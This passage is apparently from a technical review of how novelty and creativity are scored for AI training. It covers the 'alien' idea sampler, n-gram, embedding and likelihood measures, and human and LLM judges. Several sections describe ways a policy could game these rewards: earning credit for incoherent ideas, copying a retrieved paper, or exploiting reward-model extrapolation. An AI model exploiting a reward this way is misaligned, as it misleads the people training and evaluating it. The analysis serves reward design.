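As $\beta$ went from negative to positive, the share of proposals that scientists later published fell sharply, and for most properties they took longer to publish the ones they did. But scientists would also neglect bad proposals, so Sourati and Evans needed a test of merit that didn't depend on publication. For two of the energy-related properties, they used physical theory to estimate how strongly each material would have the property. For diseases, they used how close the drug and the disease were in a network of interacting proteins. Unlike the share published, the average theoretical score held up until $\beta$ was nearly 0.4.

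They summarised the difference between these two declines as an "expectation gap":

$$\text{gap} = E[\beta \mid \text{plausible}] - E[\beta \mid \text{discoverable}]$$

Suppose a designer tries $\beta$ at −0.4, 0 and 0.4. Of the proposals that scientists later publish, 60%, 30% and 10% come from these settings respectively, so their average $\beta$ is −0.20. Of the proposals that theory rates as promising, 30%, 35% and 35% come from them, so their average is 0.02. Subtracting the first average from the second gives a gap of 0.22. A positive gap means that moving away from the crowd reduces discoverability faster than promise.

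Sourati and Evans had theoretical scores for 178 of their 404 properties, and the vast majority had a clearly positive gap. Values of $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.3 were the most consistently promising. This is good evidence that there are plausible ideas people are unlikely to have, but it rests on calculations, and a drug that is close to a disease in a protein network may still not help patients.

### From papers to idea atoms

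Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, applied the same approach to research directions, which combine several concepts and so are more complex than a material paired with a property. They call a direction "alien" if it is coherent but the current research community is unlikely to propose it.

Artiles and colleagues began with 16,068 papers about language models, published at nine conferences between 2017 and 2025. A language model summarised each paper's methods and split the summaries into 82,255 short statements that made sense on their own. An algorithm then grouped statements with similar meanings into 273 clusters, called idea atoms. One atom is the "reversal curse", the tendency of language models to learn a fact in one direction but not in reverse. Another is using a model's written criticism to improve a prompt. The average paper contains 3.38 atoms,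 so they treated each of the 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms as a candidate idea.

Coherence is how plausibly the atoms fit together in one paper. A small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) learned to predict each atom in a paper from the atoms before it. For a set $S$ of atoms $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the coherence score is the average log probability:

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

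If the model gives three atoms probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is −2.3, the same as if each had a probability of 0.1. A high score means that the set resembles the contents of published papers, but the idea can still fail when someone tries it.

### Matching ideas to researchers

To estimate availability, Artiles and colleagues trained a model to match ideas with researchers. A researcher's repertoire is the set of all atoms in their papers. In each training example, the model receives two to four atoms from one researcher's repertoire and has to identify the rest of that repertoire from a set that also includes many other researchers' repertoires. The two parts share no atoms, so the model can't match them by overlap and has to learn which atoms tend to occur together in one person's work.

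After training, the model compares a candidate idea with the repertoires of 39,791 researchers. The availability score $A(S)$ is the median similarity among the ten closest researchers, and unavailability is $U(S) = -A(S)$. The median prevents one person with very broad interests from making an idea look available. If the closest researcher has a similarity of 0.9 and the next nine have 0.3, the score is 0.3, which is lower than the 0.6 an idea would get if all ten had a similarity of 0.6.

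This precaution matters because the broadest repertoire covers 145 of the 273 atoms, while the median researcher's covers four. Artiles and colleagues tested the matching model on sets that only one or two prolific authors covered. It placed none of them in the most available quarter of the test sets, while a simpler model, which learned to distinguish real sets from random ones without considering authors, placed 26% there. Distances in a network of authors and atoms were also less useful than in materials science, because research on language models is so interconnected that every atom is within two steps of every other.

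Artiles and colleagues also tested the model on 2,779 researchers who first appeared in the collection in 2025 and whose work was new to the model. For each researcher, they chose three atoms that the person had used in separate papers but never together, and removed them from the visible repertoire. The model rated this combination as a better match for the researcher than one belonging to someone else about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a similar test with real papers that were new to the model, the figure was about 55%. Availability therefore gives some information about what people are in a position to think of, but the estimate for any one person and idea is noisy.

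### Combining the scores

The final score combines coherence and unavailability after converting each to a z-score, which is its distance from the average of all candidates in standard deviations:

$$F_\beta(S) = (1-\beta)\,z_C(S) + \beta\,z_U(S)$$

Here $\beta$ runs from 0 to 1. Three invented ideas illustrate how it changes the ranking.

| Idea | $z_C$ | $z_U$ | $F$ at β = 0 | $F$ at β = 0.7 | $F$ at β = 0.9 |
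|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.50 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Unusual but coherent | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Incoherent | −2.5 | 2.0 | −2.50 | 0.65 | 1.55 |

The familiar idea scores highest until $\beta$ reaches 0.4, and the incoherent one scores highest above 0.75. Because the formula adds the two terms, enough unavailability can compensate for any amount of incoherence.

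Artiles and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.7$ by having a language model rate the ideas that each setting produced, and giving originality about twice the weight of coherence. At 0.7, the average coherence rating was 3.44 on a five-level scale, only slightly above the 3.32 for random combinations. At 0.8 it fell to 3.22, below the rating for random combinations, so the useful range is narrow.

The system ranked all 3.35 million sets and kept the top 300. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 then turned each set into a short research proposal that used all three atoms.

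### How good the ideas were

For comparison, Artiles and colleagues gave the full list of atoms to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked each for novel and feasible combinations. They also drew combinations at random. Claude wrote up the combinations from every method, so differences in the results should reflect the choice of atoms and not the writing.

| Source of ideas | Overall rating by people (of 5) | Novelty rating by people (of 5) | Wins in a contest judged by GPT-5.5 | Average rank of research reports (1 = best) |
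|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien sampler | 4.03 | 3.90 | 55.6% | 0.63 |
| Claude | 4.03 | 3.80 | 48.9% | 0.57 |
| Gemini | 3.68 | 3.70 | 54.4% | 0.50 |
| Random | 3.75 | 3.60 | 41.1% | 0.30 |

Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated the ideas, and each idea received only one rating. The novelty ratings have standard errors of about 0.2 to 0.4, so the differences between sources could easily be due to chance. The human ratings therefore don't establish that the alien ideas were more novel, although they give no sign that the ideas were worse.

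The contest used 50 ideas per source. From each pair, GPT-5.5 chose the plausible idea that was less likely to come from the research community. The alien sampler barely beat Gemini overall, but its win rate rose to 72% when Artiles and colleagues kept only the better half of each source's ideas. That matters to a researcher who wants a few good suggestions from a long list. For the last column, an automated system ran experiments on ten ideas per source and wrote reports, which GPT-5.5 compared. In a check of this judging, GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

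The largest difference was in variety. When asked 300 separate times, Claude included the same atom, a method for interpreting neural networks, in 43% of its answers. Its 300 answers contained an estimated 57 effectively distinct ideas, compared with 225 for the alien sampler. However, asking Claude for all 300 ideas in one prompt raised its figure to 198, so this simple change achieved most of the gain. Two of the paper's authors co-founded Tiptree, a company that develops research-discovery tools, which is another reason to want a larger independent evaluation.

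### Predicting the papers of 2025

Artiles and colleagues also tested whether the scores could predict real research. They rebuilt the whole system from papers published before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible sets of three. They then checked how many of the 10,000 highest-scoring sets matched the 2,424 distinct three-atom sets found in papers from 2025. A random selection of 10,000 sets would match about 21. In 1,411 of the 2,424 sets, the three atoms had never appeared together in any earlier paper in the collection, and a random selection would match about 12 of these.

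| β | Matches with 2025 papers | Compared with chance | Strictly new matches | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 35.9 times | 29 | 2.35 times |
| 0.4 | 453 | 21.4 times | 40 | 3.24 times |
| 0.6 | 31 | 1.5 times | 16 | 1.3 times |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.5 times | at most 7 | at most 0.6 times |

The figure of 35.9 times chance reflects coherence alone, because availability has no effect at $\beta = 0$. It also includes 299 sets that had already appeared in identical form in earlier papers. Including availability, at $\beta = 0.4$, increases the number of strictly new matches from 29 to 40 but reduces the total number of matches by 309.

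At the setting that generated the 300 ideas, the system found fewer matches than a random selection would. Artiles and colleagues suggest that the community may need more than a year to reach such ideas, which is consistent with the longer waiting times that Sourati and Evans found. But there would also be few matches if the ideas were bad. A backtest like this works best for ideas close to what people are already doing, and it becomes less useful for judging whether ideas are good as a system gets better at finding ones that people won't have.

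Individual cases are encouraging but hand-picked. The atoms behind *Judge Decoding*, a 2025 paper that one reviewer called a novel approach, ranked 1,489th on coherence alone, first at $\beta = 0.5$, and 21st at $\beta = 0.7$. Artiles and colleagues chose this example after seeing which papers the system had matched.

The system only recombines existing atoms, so an idea that depends on a new concept can't appear in the ranking at any value of $\beta$. In the test, the system dropped about 26% of the statements extracted from the 2025 papers because they were not close enough to any existing atom.

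### Why an idea might be missing

The proposal assumes that people probably haven't thought of a coherent idea if no group of researchers is close to it. Missing data is one other reason an idea might seem far from every group. Publications leave out what researchers read, discuss and try privately, and the collection covers only papers about language models. If roboticists routinely combine three concepts that language-model researchers never combine, the idea will look alien even though it is well known in robotics. Artiles and colleagues therefore call their estimate a lower bound on availability. A training reward based on it would sometimes favor ideas that many people already have.

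The second explanation is that people had the idea and dropped it. Failed experiments often go unpublished, so they leave the same gap in the literature as experiments nobody imagined. In *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), an earlier version of their paper, Sourati and Evans hoped that knowing where the experts are would help identify possibilities that had been "tried and abandoned". The idea is that if many experts work near a gap, they have probably looked into it. The 2023 version still lists using such negative knowledge as future work.

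The matching model offers some protection here because it learns from researchers' whole repertoires, without data on which atoms they published together. If dozens of researchers know all three atoms but none has published them together, the model tends to rate the set as available. The idea then gets little credit, since those researchers could have tried and rejected it. A simple count of published combinations would treat it as completely new. The protection fails when only a few people tried the idea, or when outsiders can immediately see that it isn't worth trying.

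Coherence is supposed to filter out bad ideas, but it is learned from published papers, which are mostly successes and include few examples of combinations that looked sensible and failed. Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that scientists tend to apply a new method to the best cases first, so its returns fall as a field matures. This is a reason to look beyond crowded areas, but also to be cautious about the gaps, since researchers passed over some of them because the method suited them poorly.

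People may also avoid an idea because it is dangerous or unethical. The availability score doesn't distinguish these ideas from overlooked ones, so a search for unavailable directions in a field such as virology could turn up ideas that researchers have chosen not to pursue. Artiles and colleagues therefore apply the method only to literatures where they consider recombination low-risk, and they recommend screening the results.

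Finally, the community changes, so a model of availability in this field can go out of date within months. Almost half of the 16,068 papers came from 2025. Publishing the system's proposals would make the model outdated sooner, because an idea becomes available once people have read it. Anyone who runs the same ranking on the same data will also get the same 300 ideas. A designer can retrain the availability model, which took under 14 hours on four graphics processors, but the target would then change during a longer training run.

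### From ranking ideas to training on them

Sourati and Evans scored a fixed list of candidates and kept the best ones, as did Artiles and colleagues. Neither team used its scores to train a policy. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a training run with human availability as the reward, though some related methods reward other kinds of novelty.

- *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a bonus to correct solutions whose reasoning is surprising to a frozen copy of the model. The reference set is what one model tends to write, which may differ from what people tend to think.
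- *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trains a model to write research proposals. In one variant, part of the reward depends on whether each step of the reasoning introduces a new direction compared with the steps before it.
- *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) rewards research ideas according to how well they work when a system carries them out. Adding a penalty for resembling the previous round's ideas did not markedly improve results.

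Artiles and colleagues could score every set of three from their 273 atoms in under 15 minutes, so there is little reason to train a policy to choose sets. They estimate that the whole field of AI would need about 30,000 atoms, which gives roughly 4.5 trillion sets. Scoring them all at the same speed would take nearly 40 years, so a policy that learned which sets to score could be useful. But training a policy on $F$ would differ from ranking sets by $F$ in several ways.

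The first difference is that a policy can repeat ideas. A ranking contains each set once, so the top 300 are 300 different sets. Once a policy trained to maximise $F$ has found the best idea, it scores highest by producing that idea every time. The alien sampler's clearest advantage was its variety, which would disappear unless the designer rewarded it separately.

In the ranking, z-scores compare each idea with all 3.35 million candidates. Comparing ideas only with the current batch of outputs during training would cause two problems. First, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this magnifies small differences between increasingly similar outputs, much as standard GRPO does, so the reward keeps ranking them while real diversity falls. Second, it would change the balance between coherence and availability. If every idea in a batch were about equally coherent,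 tiny differences in coherence would affect the z-scores as much as large differences in availability. The designer can prevent both problems by calculating the means and standard deviations once, from a fixed set of candidates.

Flaws in the formula would also matter more in training than in ranking. At $\beta = 0.7$, the unusual but coherent idea in the earlier example scores 0.85, while an incoherent idea with $z_C = -4$ and $z_U = 4$ would score 1.6. A person who notices such ideas at the top of a ranking can lower $\beta$, but in training every update would make them more likely. Requiring a minimum level of coherence would remove this incentive, but the policy could still exploit errors in either model.

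Even a perfect coherence score would only measure whether an idea resembles a publishable combination. The reward would need another term for value, that is, whether the idea works or is worth pursuing. For a research proposal, estimating value could require running an experiment, which is far slower than scoring three atoms.

For most creative tasks, the designer would also have to build the record of human ideas. Scientific papers have author names and publication dates, and chess has large databases of human games from which to estimate what would surprise a player, but there is no comparable record of which metaphors for sleep occur to which people. The policy's outputs would be free text, so the designer would have to convert each output into atoms before scoring it, or measure its distance from existing writing directly.

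## Measuring distance from existing text

A designer who has no record of who has had which ideas can still compare an output with existing text. A program can do this automatically, which matters because a training run scores many thousands of outputs. It can look for matching word sequences, compare the meanings of whole passages, search for related documents, or compute how probable the wording is under a language model. All four methods can give high scores to outputs that a reader would find stale or senseless, but they fail on different outputs.

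### Matching word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. N-gram novelty is the extent to which a text's sequences are missing from a reference set, usually a huge collection of web pages. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, turned this into a score called the Creativity Index. For a minimum length $L$, they count the words that don't belong to any sequence of $L$ or more words found in the collection. Dividing by the length of the text gives its L-uniqueness, $U_L$. The index adds up the results for a range of lengths, typically 5 to 12:

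$$\text{CI}(x) = \sum_{L=5}^{12} U_L(x)$$

Suppose a 20-word text contains one eight-word sequence from the web and no other match of five words or more. For $L$ from 5 to 8, 12 of the 20 words are new, so $U_L$ is 0.6. For $L$ from 9 to 12 nothing matches, so $U_L$ is 1. The index is 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 1 = 6.4, out of a possible 8.

Checking every sequence in a 500-word story would take about 125,000 searches. DJ Search, an algorithm designed by Lu and colleagues, takes at most 1,000. It extends a sequence one word at a time until the sequence no longer appears in the collection, then drops the first word and continues from the same end point. An exact search takes milliseconds, so scoring a story takes seconds. DJ Search can also find close paraphrases by comparing the meanings of individual words, but it runs this slower check only on the documents most similar to the text.

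Lu and colleagues found that professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than language models. Training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by 30.1% when only exact matches counted, but by 8.9% when close paraphrases counted too. This suggests that the training narrowed the models' phrasing more than their content.

The index depends heavily on what the collection contains. A model trained on private or very recent text missing from the collection can copy that text without lowering its score. A famous poem scores zero because the collection contains it, so Lu and colleagues had to filter copies of the human texts from the collection before scoring them.

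### What professional writers call creative

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether n-gram novelty identifies creative phrases. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from *New Yorker* fiction and had two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write 50 passages with similar content. The researchers could search both models' training data because it is public. A follow-up added ten passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

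Twenty-six professional writers made 8,618 judgments of 2,783 expressions. An expression counted as creative if the writer found it novel and it made sense both on its own and in the passage. Saakyan and colleagues call making sense in the passage "pragmaticality".

They measured n-gram novelty with a probability for each word $w_i$:

$$P(w_i) = \frac{\text{count}(c_i\,w_i)}{\text{count}(c_i)}$$

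Here $c_i$ is the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the training data. If "the bottom of the" occurs 1,000 times and "heart" follows it 20 times, the probability of "heart" is 0.02. The novelty of an expression is its perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of its words' probabilities. Three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 have a perplexity of 10.

Novelty predicted creativity. An increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative, which would raise a 5% chance to about 9%. But about 91% of the judgments in the most novel quarter were still "not creative", so a reward for reaching that quarter would go to an uncreative expression about nine times in ten. This doesn't make the measure worthless, because creative expressions were rare everywhere, and the writers marked only 7% of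 expressions as novel.

The measure also missed good writing. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers". A writer praised it as vivid and emotionally foreshadowing, although its word sequences are ordinary.

In the human passages, n-gram novelty had no detectable effect on whether an expression fitted its context. In the models' passages, each standard deviation increase in novelty lowered the odds of fitting by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2. The follow-up found a similar tendency in GPT-5 and Claude, but it covered too few passages for a confident conclusion. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" scored high on novelty, but a writer judged that it didn't fit. A reward for n-gram novelty would therefore push a policy toward wording that these models are most likely to get wrong.

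### Comparing meanings

*Creative Priming* compares responses by the angle between their embeddings, the vectors that represent their meaning. The distance between two texts $x$ and $y$, with embeddings $e_x$ and $e_y$, is usually 1 minus the cosine of that angle:

$$d(x, y) = 1 - \frac{e_x \cdot e_y}{\lVert e_x \rVert\,\lVert e_y \rVert}$$

This takes little compute because each output needs one pass through a fairly small network, and the designer can compute the reference set's vectors in advance.

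Suppose the reference set contains the sentence "Sleep wrapped around her like a warm blanket", and a model writes these two sentences:

- **Quilt:** "Slumber swaddled the girl as snugly as a cosy quilt."
- **Resignation:** "At the end of the day, sleep is a letter of resignation, turned down first thing in the morning."

The quilt sentence paraphrases the old comparison in unusual words. The resignation sentence makes a new comparison, but 16 of its 19 words belong to stock sequences: "at the end of the day", "is a letter of resignation" and "first thing in the morning". If the web contains no other matching sequences, the scores might look like this, with invented embedding distances:

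| Sentence | Words that are new at $L = 5$ | Creativity Index (of 8) | Embedding distance from the blanket sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quilt | 100% | 8.0 | 0.15 |
| Resignation | 16% | 6.8 | 0.60 |

An n-gram reward would favour the quilt, and an embedding reward would favour the resignation letter. The full index shows a smaller gap than the column for $L = 5$ because few stock phrases are longer than six words. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, found the same effect in real texts, using a version of the index that averages over lengths and so has a maximum of 1. With one web collection, human plots scored 0.48 and model-written plots 0.26 when only $L = 5$ counted. With lengths from 5 to 11, the scores were 0.87 and 0.78. A designer can shrink or widen the difference between two systems by choosing the range of lengths.

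A weakness of embedding distance is that it rewards changing the subject. If the task is to write a new metaphor for sleep, a paragraph about tax law would score well because it is far from every known metaphor for sleep.

### Distance from retrieved papers

No fixed set of texts covers every research question, but a designer can search for relevant papers each time. In *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory used this method to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with GRPO:

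1. A search finds four papers related to the question.
2. The policy proposes eight ideas.
3. An embedding model compares each idea with the four papers and averages the cosine similarities to give $S$.
4. The idea receives an innovation score of $10 \times (1 - S)$. If the score is above 5, the novelty reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

The policy could earn another point for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. It learned the format within a few steps, and then the novelty reward began to rise. The average novelty score of its ideas rose from 49.36 to 62.06. When asked for a way to predict RNA's three-dimensional structure, the untrained model combined two standard components. After training, it proposed a "dual-branch transformer" and a "differentiable physics engine".

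The later proposal is more specific, but using specific vocabulary is also an easy way to change a text's vector. The reward has no term for value, and the laboratory's researchers warn that optimising novelty alone risks producing implausible ideas, so they recommend adding rewards for rigour and feasibility.

Averaging over the four papers also allows the policy to be rewarded for copying. Suppose it copies one of them word for word, so that the similarities are 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 0.475, the innovation score is 5.25, and the copy receives the full reward. Using the highest similarity instead of the average would make the score zero.

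The threshold is useful because it removes any extra reward for drifting further from the literature once an idea passes, since a score of 5.1 earns the same reward as a 9. But when all eight ideas pass, their rewards are equal, so that question provides GRPO with no training signal about novelty.

Searching is the slow part. When the laboratory tested research agents, the average time to visit a web page ranged from about 5 to 114 seconds, depending on which model ran the agent. A designer can avoid most of this delay by searching once per question and storing the vectors. The reference set then contains only what that search returned, so a copy of a paper outside those results, such as the fifth most relevant one, would probably go unnoticed.

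### Likelihood under a language model

A frozen language model can also serve as the reference set, with improbable outputs counting as novel. The usual measure is the average surprisal of an output $x$ of $T$ tokens, given the prompt $z$:

$$s(x \mid z) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, z)$$

Perplexity is $e^{s}$, so this is the same quantity that Saakyan and colleagues computed, but with probabilities from a neural network instead of counts. Computing it takes one pass through the frozen model, which a training run with a KL penalty already makes if it uses the same model. The designer needs no collection of texts, and the score reflects what the model would usually write for this prompt.

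Spelling mistakes, odd synonyms and nonsense also score as novel, because they are improbable too. Averaging over words can also hide a new idea. If the model gives each of the ten words in the quilt sentence a probability of 0.1, the sentence's perplexity is 10. In the resignation sentence, the model might give 17 predictable words a probability of 0.5 and two unexpected ones a probability of 0.001, for a perplexity of 3.8. Likelihood would then rank the quilt sentence as more novel, even though its comparison is stale.

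### Checking the measures against people

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* tested several measures on pairs of groups that should differ in creativity. The first group in each row of this table is the one the paper labelled creative.

| Texts compared | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Spread of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots by people / by language models | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.03 / 7.36 | 0.447 / 0.421 |
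| Unconventional / conventional solutions to practical problems | 0.76 / 0.75 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 0.402 / 0.402 |
| Introductions of accepted / rejected papers | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.62 / 8.50 | 0.420 / 0.435 |

For the last column, a language model extracted five main concepts from each text, and the researchers averaged the embedding distances between them. They did this for only 30 texts per group.

The Creativity Index separates the groups only for plots. There, "creative" meant that a person had written the plot, so the index may be detecting the habits of language models. Lu, Sclar and colleagues do use it to detect machine-written text. For the practical problems, the researchers had rephrased all the solutions in a similar style, which left few differences in wording to measure even though the ideas differed. The index has a related difficulty with the papers, since scientists often present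 new ideas in formulaic language.

Perplexity does worse. Human-written plots have slightly lower perplexity than model-written ones, but the difference is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 4 within each group.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked people to rate 200 short stories, half from an online writing forum and half written by five recent language models. The Creativity Index correlated with the creativity ratings at 0.07. Perplexity correlated weakly and negatively with nearly all the ratings (most strongly with effectiveness, at −0.23), so readers slightly preferred predictable prose. Stories whose sentences differed more in meaning also tended to receive lower creativity ratings.

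These results are a strong reason not to treat n-gram novelty or perplexity as a measure of creativity. They are weaker evidence about embeddings, because both studies measured how much the parts of one text differ from each other, which is a kind of diversity, and neither tested a text's embedding distance from a reference set.

### A score built from two likelihoods

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, tried to fix the main weakness of likelihood by adding a term for value. Their context-based score for an output $x$ and a prompt $z$ is

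$$s(z, x) = \lambda_v \log p(z \mid x) - \lambda_o \log p(x \mid z)$$

The first term, value, is high when the prompt is easy to guess from the output. If a reader can tell that a text must be the answer to "write a dark sonnet", it is probably dark and a sonnet. The second term, originality, is high when the model was unlikely to write this output for this prompt. In the experiments, both weights are 1.

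A frozen copy of the original model computes both terms:

1. It reads the prompt and the output, and gives the probability of each token in the output.
2. It reads the output followed by a request to name the instruction behind it, and gives the probability of each token in the original prompt. For poems, the request begins "Try to guess what instruction led to the following poem".
3. The program divides each probability by that of the most probable token at the same position, takes logarithms, and averages them over the length of the text.

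Suppose an output has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, and the most probable tokens at those positions have 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The ratios are 1, 0.25 and 0.033, so originality is 1.60. If the ratios for the prompt's tokens are 1, 0.5 and 0.8, value is −0.31, and the total score is 1.29.

Without the division, originality would dominate, because people can phrase the same request in many ways, which makes any exact wording improbable. When Franceschelli and Musolesi left out the division, the trained models' poems became more ungrammatical and repetitive.

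With equal weights, the basic formula has an awkward property. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\log p(z \mid x) - \log p(x \mid z) = \log p(z) - \log p(x)$$

The prompt is fixed, so $\log p(z)$ is a constant. If the model's probabilities satisfied the theorem exactly, the score would reward any text that is improbable in general, whether or not it answers the prompt. Averaging over length changes this. With a 10-token prompt and a 100-token poem, each prompt token counts ten times as much as each poem token, and this extra weight rewards the poem for fitting the prompt. With a long prompt and a short answer, each answer token would count more than each prompt token, so a designer should set the weights with typical lengths in mind.

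The results depend on the task. In an early round of poetry experiments, Franceschelli and Musolesi trained Llama 3 8B on five styles and five tones, then tested it on other styles and tones. They looked for the longest sequence of tokens that each generated poem shared with any of about 84,000 public-domain poems.

| Training | Poems free of noisy text | Poems that follow the form's rules for lines | Longest copied sequence (tokens) |
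|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33% | 8 |
| Context-based score | 100% | 53% | 41 |
| Same, with value and originality rescaled separately in each batch | 40% | 27% | 6 |

The plain score made the poems fit their forms better, but at least one poem now copied 41 tokens. The score doesn't penalise this, because a memorised passage can still be an unlikely response to an unusual prompt. Rescaling the two terms gave originality more influence and removed the long copies, but most of the poems then contained noisy text.

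In early experiments on mathematics, the score barely changed accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, accuracy rose from 77.96% to 78.97%, a gain of about 13 problems out of 1,319. On the harder MATH set, it fell from 33.55% to 33.38%. The solutions became only slightly more varied in meaning.

Franceschelli and Musolesi also trained two models on NoveltyBench, a set of tasks for testing creativity and diversity. On these tasks, dividing by the most probable token's probability mainly kept the value term from falling. They conclude from all three kinds of task that the score can improve the quality and diversity of outputs. However, greater diversity doesn't show that the answers were new to people.

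Training on the score takes a lot of computation, but it needs no human ratings or separate reward model, so it is attractive for tasks that have neither. Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that a policy might still hack the score, raising its reward without making its output more original or valuable. This is possible because the score rewards improbable text, which can be meaningless, and outputs that make the request easy to guess, which can simply repeat it.

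### Matching the measure to the task

For poems and stories, n-gram matching is most useful as a safeguard against copying, because it identifies the copied passage and its exact source. It is therefore better used to penalize long matches than to reward rare wording, since a bonus for rare wording would mostly go to expressions that professional writers don't find creative.

Embedding distance works better when the idea matters more than the wording, as with metaphors or unusual uses for a brick. The reference set should contain the usual answers to the same prompt, and the reward should depend on the distance to the nearest one. For research ideas, the distance is measured to the nearest retrieved paper. Rewriting the idea and the papers as short summaries in a common style first helps keep unusual jargon from counting as novelty.

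Likelihood suits short answers to prompts that have no collection of earlier answers. A one-word answer has no predictable words that could obscure a surprising choice. For tasks that need longer outputs and have no quality rating, the context-based score is worth trying, along with a separate check for copying.

None of these measures suits programs or mathematical proofs very well. Renaming every variable changes a program's text without changing what it does, so the designer should compare how solutions work.

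A designer can also require an output to be far from existing text in both wording and meaning. This would reject a copied passage and the quilt sentence. It would also reject the resignation letter, unless the wording test checked only for long matches. A random string would pass both tests, so the reward still needs a judge or some other measure of value.

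## Using people and language models as judges of creativity

A judge is a person or model whose ratings serve as a reward or a test. Since people can't read every output in a training run, designers either train a model to imitate a limited number of human ratings or prompt an existing language model to rate the outputs. In both cases, the policy learns to produce outputs that fit the particular preferences those ratings reflect.

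### From votes to a reward

The standard procedure has three steps:

1. People compare two outputs for the same prompt and say which is better.
2. A reward model learns to give the preferred output a higher score.
3. GRPO or a similar method trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first output. If $r_w$ is the score of the preferred output and $r_l$ the score of the other, the reward model learns by minimising

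$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the preferred story scores 1.5 and the other scores 0.5, the predicted probability of that preference is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss rises to 1.31, so training raises the preferred story's score relative to the other's.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its comparisons from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to writing prompts and other users vote on them. Vote counts reflect more than quality. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers paired two stories only if the more popular one was also the more recent. Readers also favoured longer stories, which won 65% of pairs until the researchers removed enough pairs to correct the imbalance. The final dataset has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. A small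 reward model trained on a much larger set without the length correction was less accurate and mostly preferred the longer story.

The preferences in this data come from Reddit voters. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a surprising joke. A statistical analysis of the pairs also linked winning to introspection and dark humour, and losing to long passages of world-building. A novelist who dislikes twist endings would often disagree with a reward based on these preferences.

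Optimisation introduces a taste other than the voters', because the policy soon produces stories unlike any that people voted on, and their scores depend on how the reward model extrapolates. Fein and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Their reward model selected the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt, and 46 people compared the two. People chose the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time, though these comparisons should have been easy.

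### How often judges agree with people

The same reward model had agreed with Reddit voters 78% of the time on human-written stories. The table compares this with other results, including those from *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), in which Li, Lei and colleagues trained a storytelling judge at the Chinese company Alibaba. An off-the-shelf judge is a general language model with no extra training for the task. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

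| Judge | Texts compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Small off-the-shelf models | Human stories on Reddit | 56–60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off the shelf | Human stories on Reddit | 73% |
| LitBench reward model | Human stories on Reddit | 78% |
| LitBench reward model | Its best and worst GPT stories | 56% |
| LitBench reward model | Five other writing tests, mostly of machine-written text | 47–67% |
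| Gemini 2.5 Pro, off the shelf | Story continuations, judged by screenwriters | 60% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, off the shelf | Story continuations, judged by screenwriters | 62% |
| Alibaba's Bradley–Terry model | Story continuations, judged by screenwriters | 54% |
| Alibaba's reasoning judge | Story continuations, judged by screenwriters | 68% |

Alibaba's best judge writes an analysis of both stories before choosing one. To train it, Li and colleagues started with more than 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write explanations for the labels and kept about 1,400 pairs on which Gemini agreed with the screenwriters whichever story came first. They trained the judge to imitate these explanations, then used GRPO to reward correct verdicts on the remaining pairs and on additional pairs that several commercial models had labelled unanimously. An appendix describes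 the preference data as machine annotations, so it is unclear how much the screenwriters shaped the judge's final preferences.

In *LitBench*, by contrast, adding written reasoning lowered a trained judge's accuracy to 72%. The difference may be because this judge was trained only to imitate GPT-4.1's reasoning, while Alibaba's judge was also trained to reach correct verdicts. The Bradley–Terry model may also have done worse because it had fewer human labels than its counterpart in *LitBench*.

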